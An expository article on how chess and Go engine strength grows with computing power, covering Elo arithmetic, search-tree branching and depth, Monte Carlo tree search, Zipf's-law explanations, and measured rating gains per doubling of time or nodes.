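# Logarithmic Returns to Compute and Skill in Game Playing, Solvers and Theorem Proving

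## What is being measured when a machine plays better than people

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and computes a move. Engines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, Go programs did the same in 2016, and both have kept improving. Their developers track the improvement with ratings, which are numbers that predict how two players will score against each other. Hobbyists and researchers have kept such ratings for decades, often with notes on the hardware. Games are therefore one of the few fields with both a scale of skill that runs from beginners to far beyond the world champion and a record of the computing power behind many of the steps.

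That record repeatedly shows that, over a wide range, multiplying a program's computing power by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed number of points to its rating. This relation is usually called logarithmic returns. It raises the question of how much results improve if computing power or skill keeps rising after a program surpasses the best human, which is the subject of the following sections.

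The question matters to people who forecast AI research because they want to know whether a thousand times more computing, or a machine researcher well above the human level, would produce much more or only a little more, and games provide almost the only data on skilled work above the human level. People have long looked to chess for general lessons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped that the problem of computer chess would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems", in a passage that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reproduces. AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, studied chess to find out whether progress comes in sudden jumps. It took the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list for each year from 1984 to 2018 and looked for any single step worth ten years of earlier progress. It found none, and the largest step,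 in 2008, was worth four years.

Economists have used games in a similar way. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) treated chess and Go as "bellwethers" and studied them alongside weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, they found that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. People disagree about whether a pattern from board games carries over to research, partly because a game has a best possible result and research may not.

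### From Shannon to Stockfish 19

Shannon published "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" in 1950. In the same period Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm that he had to carry out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played complete games on an IBM mainframe. In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

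In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined about 200 million chess positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later, in 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

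In 2017 DeepMind followed with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat Stockfish, the leading free chess engine. Stockfish then judged positions with formulas that people had written and tuned. Its developers first kept improving it by the old methods, and Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, according to the Stockfish team. Later in 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and in 2024 they removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in version 16.1. Version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 in the team's own tests.

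Deep Blue and AlphaZero illustrate two ways of using computation. Search compute is what a program uses to choose its current move. Deep Blue, for example, searched 200 million positions per second. Training compute is what developers use beforehand for the program to learn to play. Present-day Stockfish needs both, since its developers had to train version 19's network only once, on hundreds of billions of positions, but anyone who runs the engine needs search compute for every move.

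A rating therefore describes a program running on particular hardware with a particular amount of thinking time. In 2008, for example, the testers who compile the Swedish list moved some of the programs from a 1200 MHz machine to a much faster one, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points. The top rating also jumped, but AI Impacts could attribute only part of that jump to the new hardware, because a strong new engine, Rybka 3, arrived at the same time.

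### The Elo scale

The ratings in question are Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human chess players. They predict an expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the expected score of the stronger player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 0 the formula gives 0.50. With D = 400 it gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

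The Elo formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each player a positive number called a strength. Leaving draws aside, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so a player of strength 10 beats a player of strength 1 ten times for every loss. Odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite against C, then A is a 100-to-1 favourite against C in this model. Because sums are easier to handle than products, the Elo system takes the base-10 logarithm of the strength and multiplies it by 400. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and every 100 points multiply the odds by about 1.78, whatever the players' ratings.

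Equal rating gains on this scale do not produce equal gains in results. A player who gains 100 rating points on an equal opponent goes from an expected score of 0.50 to 0.64, which is 14 more points scored in a hundred games. If the player already leads by 600, another 100 rating points raise the expected score only from 0.969 to 0.983, or about 1.3 more points in a hundred games. The odds improve by the same factor in both cases, but in the second the player was already scoring nearly all the available points.

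| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Gain from 100 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.140 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.089 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.038 |
| 600 | 0.969 | 0.013 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.004 |

Two effects that look logarithmic combine here. Each additional unit of computing adds fewer rating points, and each additional rating point adds less to the score against a fixed opponent. The flattening in the table comes from the Elo formula alone and would occur in any contest that Elo ratings describe, including one without draws.

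Draws can also reduce the measured rating gap between two players. The developers of Stockfish give the example of a match between two engines with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing win. The expected score is only 0.585, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Applying the same formula to only the 21 decisive games would give a lead of about 390. The rating scale has no upper limit, but the quality of play in chess does, because every position has a game value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. Nobody has computed the value of the starting position, though most experts expect a draw, and engines of similar strength already draw nearly all their games from balanced openings.

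### Engine ratings and human ratings

Magnus Carlsen had the top human chess rating in December 2026, at 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura on the list of FIDE, the international chess federation, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). He also holds the human record, 2882, from May 2014. The best-known engine rating lists come from CCRL, a group of testers who play engines against each other. Its list for standard chess put Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026, in games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves.

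An Elo rating means something only relative to the group, or pool, of players whose games produced it. The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool would change no prediction. FIDE's pool consists of people and CCRL's of programs. Using 2021 figures, Thompson and colleagues subtracted Carlsen's 2882 from Stockfish's 3547 and concluded from the 665-point difference that the best humans stand to Stockfish as a top amateur stands to a grandmaster. The conclusion may be roughly right, but the subtraction does not support it, because the two ratings come from different pools.

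CCRL's own lists show how much an engine's rating can depend on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer Random chess, where the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order, and 3829 at Chess324, another shuffled variant. Dragon 3.3, another engine, has 3998 and 3734. Both engines are rated 264 points higher at Fischer Random, and the gap between them is 95 points on both lists. Most of the 264 points plainly comes from where each list sets its zero. Differences between engines on the same list are therefore more trustworthy than the ratings themselves, but they also depend on the conditions. The engine Halogen 16, for example, trails Stockfish 18 by 198 points at Fischer Random and 121 at Chess324.

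Only games between people and engines could link human ratings to engine ratings, and there are hardly any recent ones at full strength. The Swedish association calibrated its list against human opponents in 2000. Since then, the comparison has depended on a long chain of matches between engines, and on the assumption that odds multiply along such a chain for hundreds of rating points.

A new calibration would be hard. The Stockfish team calls a rating on the human scale "almost impossible", because a person would have to play long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. If the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish were 846 points, as the standard list implies, he could expect roughly one draw every 66 games and no wins. If it were 1289 points, the Fischer Random figure, he could expect one draw in about 830 games. The two estimates differ by more than 400 points, but both lie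 on the flat part of the curve, so a match of 20 or 30 games would most likely end in a clean sweep under either.

Handicaps make the gap between engines and people easier to measure, because they weaken the engine until results are close to even and the games are informative about relative strength. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11 on a four-core processor would be on a par with the human champion if it had a thousandth of his thinking time. This is only the developers' estimate, but it could be checked by playing games under those conditions, whereas a claim that the engine is 800 points stronger could hardly be checked through play. Engines are far stronger than any person, but the size of the gap in Elo points is not known.

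### Strength, results and worth

A claim that some machine is "much better than people" can refer to three quantities, and arguments about superhuman AI often slide between them.

One measure of a machine's play is its strength on a scale, given by an Elo rating or the Bradley-Terry strength behind it. This scale has no upper limit, and logarithmic returns usually describe gains on it. Another measure is the expected score against a particular opponent, which cannot exceed 1 and can barely change while strength rises. An engine that gains 100 points scores noticeably better against last year's engine, but its expected score against the human champion is already so close to 1 that the same gain would make almost no observable difference.

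Neither the rating nor the score measures how much the results are worth. In the earlier example, when the player's lead grows from 600 to 700 rating points, the opponent's share falls from about 3.1 points in a hundred games to about 1.7. Someone who only wants to win the match gains nothing, because the match was already safe. But someone who had to pay a fortune for each lost point would owe over two fifths less, and would pay well for the improvement.

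Outside games, the same three quantities can also change separately, as in the data of Thompson and colleagues on the oil company BP. The result is the share of wells that succeed, and a tenfold increase in computing goes with a rise of 43 percentage points in it. The worth of that rise depends on the price of a well, about $4.9 to $8.3 million for drilling onshore. The difficulty of finding oil, which corresponds to the strength of an opponent in a game, increases as the easy wells run out, so success at constant computing falls by 14 percentage points a year. On these figures, BP would have to slightly more than double its computing every year to keep its success rate level. This exponential growth in computing would not improve results, but the spending might still be worth it because without it the company would drill more and more dry wells.

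Weather prediction shows that the value of an improvement can be hard to determine even when its size is known. A tenfold increase in computing is associated with three-day forecasts that are more accurate by a third of a degree. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather prediction as a whole is worth 31.5 billion dollars a year to the American economy, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that value depends on a third of a degree. A farmer deciding whether to protect a crop from frost may care about that difference a great deal on a few nights of the year and not at all on the others.

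## Why searching ahead gives logarithmic returns

The chess algorithm that Alan Turing worked out by hand looked only two moves ahead. Looking further takes a lot of computation because the possibilities multiply. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and each leads to a position with about 35 replies, so there are about 1,225 possible lines after one move by each side and about 1.5 million after two. Programmers call one move by one side a ply, so two moves by each side make four plies. This growth affects every program that plays by looking ahead, and it is the source of the logarithm in "logarithmic returns".

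### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

The possible continuations form a tree, with a position at each node and a move along each branch. The simplest way to search it is minimax. The program follows every line to a fixed depth and gives each final position a score, for example by counting pieces, with high scores good for White. It then works backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest score among its successors, because White would choose the move leading there, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest. Finally, the program plays the move with the best score.

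The scores at the bottom of the tree are estimates. If White's queen has just taken a pawn, counting the pieces puts White ahead, but one ply later Black may take the queen. A deeper search replaces the estimate with what actually follows, which is why depth makes a program stronger.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as minimax while searching far fewer nodes. Suppose the program has found a move for White that guarantees a score of +1 and starts on a second. If the first reply it tries for Black wins a knight and brings the score down to −3, the program can drop the second move at once. Black may have a stronger reply, but White already has a better move. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves, because if it tries the knight-winning reply last, it has already searched all of Black's other replies.

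With the best move first at every node, the program has to examine all the moves of one side but only one good answer to each, so the tree branches fully only at every second ply. *Alpha-beta pruning*, a page on the chess site uchess.com, cites the exact count, which Knuth and Moore proved in 1975. With B moves in each position and a depth of D plies, the search examines

B^⌈D/2⌉ + B^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For four plies of chess that makes 2,449 instead of 1.5 million. For eight plies it makes about 3 million, so an ideal alpha-beta search reaches eight plies for about twice what minimax pays for four.

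### Depth as a logarithm

In the ideal case two more plies multiply the work by 35, so one more ply multiplies it by the square root of 35, or about 5.9. This multiplier is the effective branching factor, b. A search to depth d then takes roughly N = b^d nodes, and solving for the depth gives

d = log N / log b.

Search depth grows with the logarithm of the number of positions searched. If Deep Blue had run an ideal alpha-beta search at 200 million positions per second, it would have reached a depth of between 13 and 14 plies in three minutes. Another three minutes would have added 0.39 of a ply, and a full extra ply would have taken almost 18 minutes in total.

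| Effective branching factor | Plies from a doubling of nodes | Plies from ten times the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (plain minimax) | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 5.9 (ideal alpha-beta) | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 1.6 (selective search) | 1.5 | 4.9 |

The relation is logarithmic for any b above 1, and b sets only the slope. Faster hardware moves a program along the curve, while better pruning makes the curve steeper, so each later doubling of speed adds more depth.

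### Selective search in modern engines

An effective branching factor of 1.6 is far below what alpha-beta can achieve on 35 moves, even with perfect ordering. Engines reach such values by skipping or shortening searches that probably won't change the result. The null-move heuristic gives the opponent a free move. If a shallow search shows that the position is still so good for the side that passed that the opponent would not have allowed it, the engine skips the full search. Late move reductions search the first few moves in a position to full depth and the rest less deeply, on the assumption that the move ordering has put the best moves near the front.

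Alpha-beta drops only moves that cannot affect the choice, but both of these methods can miss a strong move that looked unpromising. "Depth 30" in an engine that uses them is a nominal figure, because many lines stop well short of it.

Measured branching factors are low. Laskos, in *Branching Factor of top engines*, quotes another forum member's test of Stockfish 3 on 24 typical positions, in which the average search grew from about 535,000 nodes at 13 plies to 2.5 million at 16. Each ply needed between 1.58 and 1.81 times as many nodes as the one before. Newer versions prune more aggressively. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, version 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position. The page defines the branching factor as the number that, raised to the power of the depth, gives the node count.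 By that definition, version 17 has a branching factor of about 1.49 at depth 50, so doubling the nodes adds about 1.7 plies.

This definition averages over the whole search, including the early plies, where the node count grows faster, whereas someone deciding whether to double the computing needs to know how much more the next ply takes. In an exchange with Shawul in the forum thread *EBF definition problem in chess wiki*, Muller prefers the ratio of the number of final positions at one depth to the number at the depth before, which he calls the marginal branching factor. The Stockfish data give total nodes instead, but growth in that total is a fair substitute. Between depths 20 and 50, version 17's count rises from about 631,000 to 423 million, or by a factor of only 1.24 per ply. At that rate, doubling the computing would add about three plies.

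The growth is uneven, however. Depth 49 took 2.3 times as many nodes as depth 48, but depth 50 took only 1.2 times as many as depth 49. Muller also considers the opening position a poor place to measure growth, because the tree there varies so much from layer to layer. Plies in version 17 aren't equivalent to plies in version 10 either, since they take less computation partly because version 17 searches less within each one.

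### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and many Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which has no fixed depth. It grows the tree one position at a time and spends most of its effort on the moves that have looked best so far. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe AlphaZero's version. From the current position the program follows moves down the tree, choosing at each step the move with the largest sum

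Q + c · p · √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move).

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. The second term is a bonus for moves with few visits. It includes a constant c and a prior probability p, a neural network's initial estimate of how good the move is. When the program reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes the estimate in the averages of all the moves that led there. It repeats this loop for a set number of visits and then usually plays the move with the most visits.

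The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so in a long search the choice of move depends mainly on Q. The network's value estimates therefore matter more than the prior probabilities it assigns to moves. Neumann and Gros explain that replacing the values with random numbers would make AlphaZero play almost at random, while giving every move the same prior would weaken it only somewhat.

Search depth grows roughly logarithmically with the number of visits. Suppose the favourite move at every node receives 70% of that node's visits. After d plies, the main line has 0.7^d of the total, and it ends when this share falls to about one visit. That takes about 19 plies with 1,000 visits and about 21 with 2,000. Here 1/0.7, or about 1.43, takes the place of the branching factor b. This is only a sketch, because the share varies from node to node in a real search, but each doubling of visits lengthens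 the main line by a similar amount.

### What an extra ply is worth

So far, the logarithmic relationship is between compute and search depth, but ratings are based on game results. An extra ply matters only if it leads the program to play a different move and that move changes the outcome.

In a simple model, each extra ply removes a fixed fraction of a program's remaining mistakes that lose games, and the odds between two programs depend on how often each makes such mistakes. Each extra ply then multiplies the odds by the same factor, which adds the same number of Elo points. Each doubling of the nodes searched adds a fixed number of plies, so it also adds a fixed number of Elo points.

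The assumption is reasonable while mistakes are common. Some traps are three plies deep and others five or nine, so each added ply exposes a few more. The assumption becomes less reasonable as play improves, because a deeper search more often chooses the same move as a shallower one. When it chooses a different move, the change is less often decisive, since both moves may lead to the same result, as in a drawn position with several safe moves.

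Programmers have long reported this pattern. In the forum thread *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a member called Don says the gain per doubling is "quite large" at low depths and much lower at high depths. He also agrees that an engine with a lower branching factor gains more from a doubling, as the depth formula implies.

Stockfish's developers measured the decline by playing version 17 against version 14 from fairly balanced openings, first with equal time and then with four times as long for version 14. When the base time was 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, the extra time cut version 14's deficit from 108 points to 11, a gain of about 98. With a base time six times as long, the same fourfold advantage gained only about 52 points.

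Much of that drop comes from draws, which compress Elo differences. *Useful data* also gives a measure based on pairs of games, in which the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed. This measure compares the number of pairs each engine won and ignores tied pairs. Between the fast and the slow games, the gain from quadrupling the time falls by about a fifth on this measure, compared with nearly half in Elo. Extra search therefore loses some value at greater depth, but less than the fall in Elo gain suggests.

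### A power law in the odds

Because Elo is itself a logarithm, the phrase "logarithmic returns" can make the returns sound worse than they are. If a rating R rises by c points for each tenfold increase in computing power C, then, with 400 points for every factor of ten in Bradley-Terry strength,

R = c · log₁₀ C + constant, and therefore strength ∝ C^(c/400).

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) points out that when a rating is linear in the logarithm of computing power, strength is a power law of computing power. The odds of winning follow the same power law.

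Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 points per tenfold increase in computing across six decades. At that rate, a doubling adds 242 × 0.301, or about 73 points. The odds grow as computing to the power of 242/400, or about 0.6, so ten times the computing multiplies them by 10^0.605, or about 4. A program that starts level with its opponent would gain as follows:

| Computing power multiplied by | Elo gain | Odds of winning, leaving draws aside | Expected score |
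|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 0.985 |

The three right-hand columns describe the same performance. Each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the rating and multiplies the odds by the same factor, while the score flattens towards 1. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Bradley-Terry strength with a lottery in which each player's strength is the number of tickets they hold, and one random draw picks the winner. Ten times the computing gives a player about four times the tickets, but their chance of winning is their share of all the tickets, which can never exceed 1.

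Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding, that performance grows linearly as computing power grows exponentially, with the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs. For chess and Go, this contrast depends on measuring performance in Elo. When Elo is converted to odds, the same data follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, which is the ordinary kind of diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which Thompson co-wrote, interprets his chess and Go results this way.

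An exponent of 1 corresponds to 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing, or about 120 per doubling. With an exponent above 1, the odds grow faster than the computing. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in both Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to complete a line. They calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from another researcher's data on the board game Hex. Elo plotted against the logarithm of computing gives straight lines in all three games, although the odds show diminishing returns in Connect Four and Pentago and increasing returns in Hex.

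The simple model of mistakes leads to the same power law. If each extra ply multiplies the odds of winning by f and requires searching b times as many nodes, the exponent is log f / log b. With b = 1.6 and an exponent of 0.6, f is about 1.33, so each ply would have to remove about a quarter of the remaining serious mistakes. This is only an illustration, because the 242-point figure compares different programs, whose methods improved along with their hardware.

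### Zipf's law as a rival explanation

The depth formula cannot explain every case of logarithmic returns. In their Connect Four and Pentago experiments, Neumann and Gros varied the size of the neural network and its training but kept the amount of search fixed, at 300 visits per move in the runs described in their 2024 paper. Ratings still rose with the logarithm of training compute and network size. In that paper, they look for the cause in how often positions occur.

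Under Zipf's law, best known from word counts, the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^α, often with α near 1. Branching games produce this pattern almost automatically. If a game has two equally likely moves at every turn, the starting position occurs in every game, each of the next two positions in half the games, each of the next four in a quarter, and so on. Ranks 4 to 7 therefore have a frequency of 1/4 and ranks 8 to 15 a frequency of 1/8, which is close to 1/n throughout. In real games, the rules smooth these steps into a line. Neumann and Gros found the pattern in random play as well as in AlphaZero's training games, and earlier researchers had found it in the openings of human chess and Go players. It therefore probably comes from the game tree itself rather than from players' preferences.

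To predict performance from these frequencies, they use a theory that Michaud and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023. In this theory, a network learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often, and each skill takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A network with room for n skills still makes errors on all the rarer ones, and under Zipf's law the total of those errors falls as n^(1−α). With α = 1.5, for example, a network would have to be four times as large to halve the remaining error.

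AlphaZero's results fit part of this explanation. In Connect Four, its networks evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and take an exact solver far longer to solve. If accuracy depended only on difficulty, the networks would have been more accurate on the rare positions. Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks were more accurate when checked against the solver.

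They then tested the link by changing the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a trained program plays something other than the move it rates highest. Lower temperatures concentrate play on fewer positions and make the tail of the frequency curve steeper. The exponent relating strength to network size changed with the tail, over a range of temperatures where the programs' chance of playing an optimal move stayed constant. Neumann and Gros conclude that the distribution of positions directly affects the scaling law. However, the relation was not the straight line the theory predicts, and at the lowest temperatures a few endlessly repeated games made up 75 to 90% of the positions visited, which makes the tail hard to interpret.

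Another problem is that the formula yields a falling error only if α is above 1, and in AlphaZero's training games α was mostly between 0.8 and 1. The theory could still be true if the skills the network learns have different frequencies from the positions that stand in for them, but then the exponents measured from positions cannot confirm it.

It is also unclear whether smaller errors explain higher ratings. In 2022 Neumann and Gros found that errors on solver-labelled positions predicted the growth in strength poorly, yet in 2024 they treated accuracy against the solver as directly related to better play. They acknowledge that there is still no full model connecting the frequency of positions to Elo.

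The account fits Checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, least well. In both, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware programs, at least, had not reached perfect play, since different training settings produced stronger ones. Captures empty the board in these games, so the tree narrows again towards the end and a few late positions become very common. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings on a Checkers board. In Oware, the larger networks became better at these easy endings and worse at openings. The largest one learned the openings early in training and later partly forgot them.

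A theory in which larger networks simply add rarer skills to the common ones does not predict this forgetting. Neumann and Gros suggest that new learning overwrites the openings first because the values of opening positions keep shifting as the program improves, while those of endings stay fixed. Removing the late positions from training did not fix the problem, so this explanation is in doubt. They also note that the trees of chess and Go do not narrow in this way, since a Go game typically ends with many pieces on the board and checkmate can come while a chessboard is still fairly full. However, they did not train networks on either game.

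## How much chess strength a doubling of compute buys

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made some of the earliest measurements in the late 1970s with his chess machine Belle. He had Belle play twenty-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. At three plies, Belle scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo points. At four plies, it scored 5½ against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. With only twenty games per match, either estimate could easily be off by 100 points. He then ran matches between all depths from four to nine plies and found that above a rating of about 2000, rating rose less than linearly with search depth.

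His rule of thumb was 100 points for every doubling of speed, or 250 for every ply. The two figures agree if each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 5.5, since that requires about two and a half doublings of speed.

Later engines show a similar pattern in matches between versions searching one ply apart. *Experiments*, a page on the chess programmer Ed Schröder's site rebel13.nl, reports such matches for his own engine, ProDeo, and for Stockfish 9. ProDeo gained 429 points when it searched two plies instead of one, 187 from six to seven, and 98 from fifteen to sixteen. Stockfish 9's largest gain was 254 points, from eight plies to nine. From 23 plies onwards, each further ply added between 13 and 35 points, except in the last match, where 100 games between depths 30 and 31 ended level.

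Gains per ply are hard to compare across engines because their plies are not equivalent. ProDeo is much weaker than Stockfish 8 in normal play, but it scored 92% against Stockfish when both searched four plies and 30% when both searched twelve. Stockfish skips so much of the search tree at low depths that its first few plies add little strength. Most testers therefore vary the thinking time or the number of nodes instead.

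### Six decades of chess programs

The figure of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power comes from comparing different programs on different machines. Thompson and colleagues collected chess programs from Alex Bernstein's of 1957 to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. They used games between programs and people up to 2006, and games between programs at the championship after that. The computing power behind the programs rose about a hundred-million-fold, or 38% a year, and their ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. A straight line of rating against the logarithm of computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. Deep Blue's designers used a similar figure to plan their hardware, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

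In Go, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same slope as in chess, 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, even though Go has far more possible moves. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. They fitted three fields outside games in the same way. In one of these, protein folding, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale of how closely a predicted shape matches the real molecule. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on which of the five fields was measured.

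These percentages do not isolate the effect of faster machines, because the estimate from a regression on computing power alone also includes the effect of any improvements in the programs' methods that accompanied the growth in computing power. Giving an existing engine ten times the hardware may therefore add much less than 242 points, or much more.

### The same engine with twice the time

Testers hold the program fixed by having an engine play against itself with unequal time or node counts. In a 2013 series with the engine Houdini 3, the side with 4,000 nodes per move was 303 points stronger than the side with 2,000. The gain shrank with each of the next ten doublings, to 179 points between 32,000 and 64,000 nodes, 115 between half a million and a million, and 79 between two and four million.

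The forum thread *Doubling of time control* discusses a similar series for Komodo 9.3, another leading engine of its day. The tester started with games of 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move and doubled the time eight times. The gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points, a total of 766 for 256 times the time. Another member objected that the tester had not specified the opening book, which makes the exact values hard to interpret.

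A member who posts as Ajedrecista fitted a Gompertz curve, which describes growth that slows as it nears a limit, to the expected score against the 10-second version. When he set the limit at 100%, the curve implied nearly constant gains of 111 to 113 points for the later doublings, and by the eighth it was 195 points too high. When he estimated the limit from the data instead, he got a score of 99.3%, or about 863 points above the 10-second version, and the average error fell from 61.5 points to 7.1. The curve with this limit predicts gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points from the next four doublings. Eight measurements are too few to locate the limit, but enough to reject a straight line for this engine.

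Schröder's matches with Stockfish 9 cover longer games. Doubling the time added 109 points when the slower side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 points at one minute and 45 points at twenty minutes, though the last figure comes from only 100 games.

In October 2021 he ran a larger set of matches, reported on rebel13.nl, with eleven engines rated from about 2600 to 3700. Each engine played itself at one second per move against two, then two against four, and so on up to sixteen. The table shows the gain from each doubling for six of them.

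| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Fruit, a much older engine, gained about 470 points from the four doublings of time, with no clear decline in the gain per doubling. Stockfish 14 gained about 112, and its strength had nearly levelled off by the end. The rise from 15 to 24 in the Stockfish row is probably chance, since the slowest matches had the fewest games.

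For Dragon, Schröder also rated the five time settings together, using matches between every pair of them. The gains were 55, 47, 44 and 34 points, slightly higher than in the separate matches but with the same decline. An earlier table on the same page lists a gain of 281 points for Dragon from one second to sixteen. That can't be a plain Elo difference, because the match score in that table, 74.4%, corresponds to about 185 points.

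### Do current engines still gain from a doubling?

*I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (Blass, March 2026) claimed that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points in chess but now adds "almost 0" for top engines. Another forum member, syzygy, replied that if doubling the time brought nothing, one could also halve it repeatedly without loss. He added that gains must be limited once an engine already has enough time to play nearly perfectly. The claim therefore can't be checked without a specified time control, the amount of thinking time each side has.

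The best test comes from the Stockfish project, which played version 17 against version 14 and went on to give version 14 six and eight times as much time as version 17. It played almost 72,000 games at each setting. It also repeated the matches with openings that give one side a clear advantage, to reduce the number of draws. The table converts the results into Elo points gained by version 14 per doubling of its time.

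| Base time per game | Openings | Average gain from the first two doublings | Gain from the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 1 minute | balanced | 26 | 12 |
| 1 minute | unbalanced | 38 | 42 |

The smallest gain was 12 points, when version 14 went from four minutes to eight in balanced openings. With unbalanced openings, the same doubling added 42 points. Someone who mostly sees games with balanced openings could reasonably call the 12-point gain almost nothing.

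Even the 12 points don't show how much the number of game pairs won by each engine changed. In balanced openings, version 17 won about ten pairs for each one it lost when version 14 had four minutes, and only three when version 14 had eight, counting a pair twice if one engine won both games. The extra time cut this ratio by more than a factor of three, but the average score hardly moved because over 85% of the pairs were tied in both cases.

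These matches varied the time given to Stockfish 14, which was five major versions old by September 2026. Newer versions may gain less from extra time, as results from very fast games suggest. In games of five seconds plus a twentieth of a second per move, with unbalanced openings, a 20% difference in time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15, which is still a considerable gain for much less than a doubling.

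Blass's claim can also hold approximately when the engine thinks for long enough. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, limited Stockfish 13 to a set number of nodes per move, from one up to 256 million, and played more than 110,000 games. On his scale, the engine rated about 1700 with 1,000 nodes, 2470 with 10,000 and 3100 with 100,000. In the forum thread *The Stockfish ELO problem*, a member reads Meloni's chart as showing a rating of about 3500 at 10 million nodes, which take roughly a second to search on a modern processor, and only marginal gains after that.

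Meloni's comparison of Stockfish's neural network with its older handwritten evaluation gives a rough estimate of the gain per doubling at high node counts. The handwritten version needed 16 times as many nodes to match the network version, so at 64 million nodes it played about as well as the network version did at 4 million. At 64 million nodes, the network version was about 100 points stronger. It therefore gained about 100 points over the four doublings from 4 to 64 million nodes, or about 25 per doubling. Near 256 million nodes the curve is almost flat, though Meloni played only a few hundred games there.

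So Blass is roughly right about long games from balanced openings. But a doubling of compute still helps the strongest engines measured when they play at a few seconds per move or less, or from unbalanced openings.

### A self-trained engine with and without search

All these series start from an engine that already searches. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026), Braun also measured play without search. He trained an AlphaZero-style chess program from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43.20. He then played the finished network against Stockfish 13 at fixed node counts, with 100 games per match. Without search, the program plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability.

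| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

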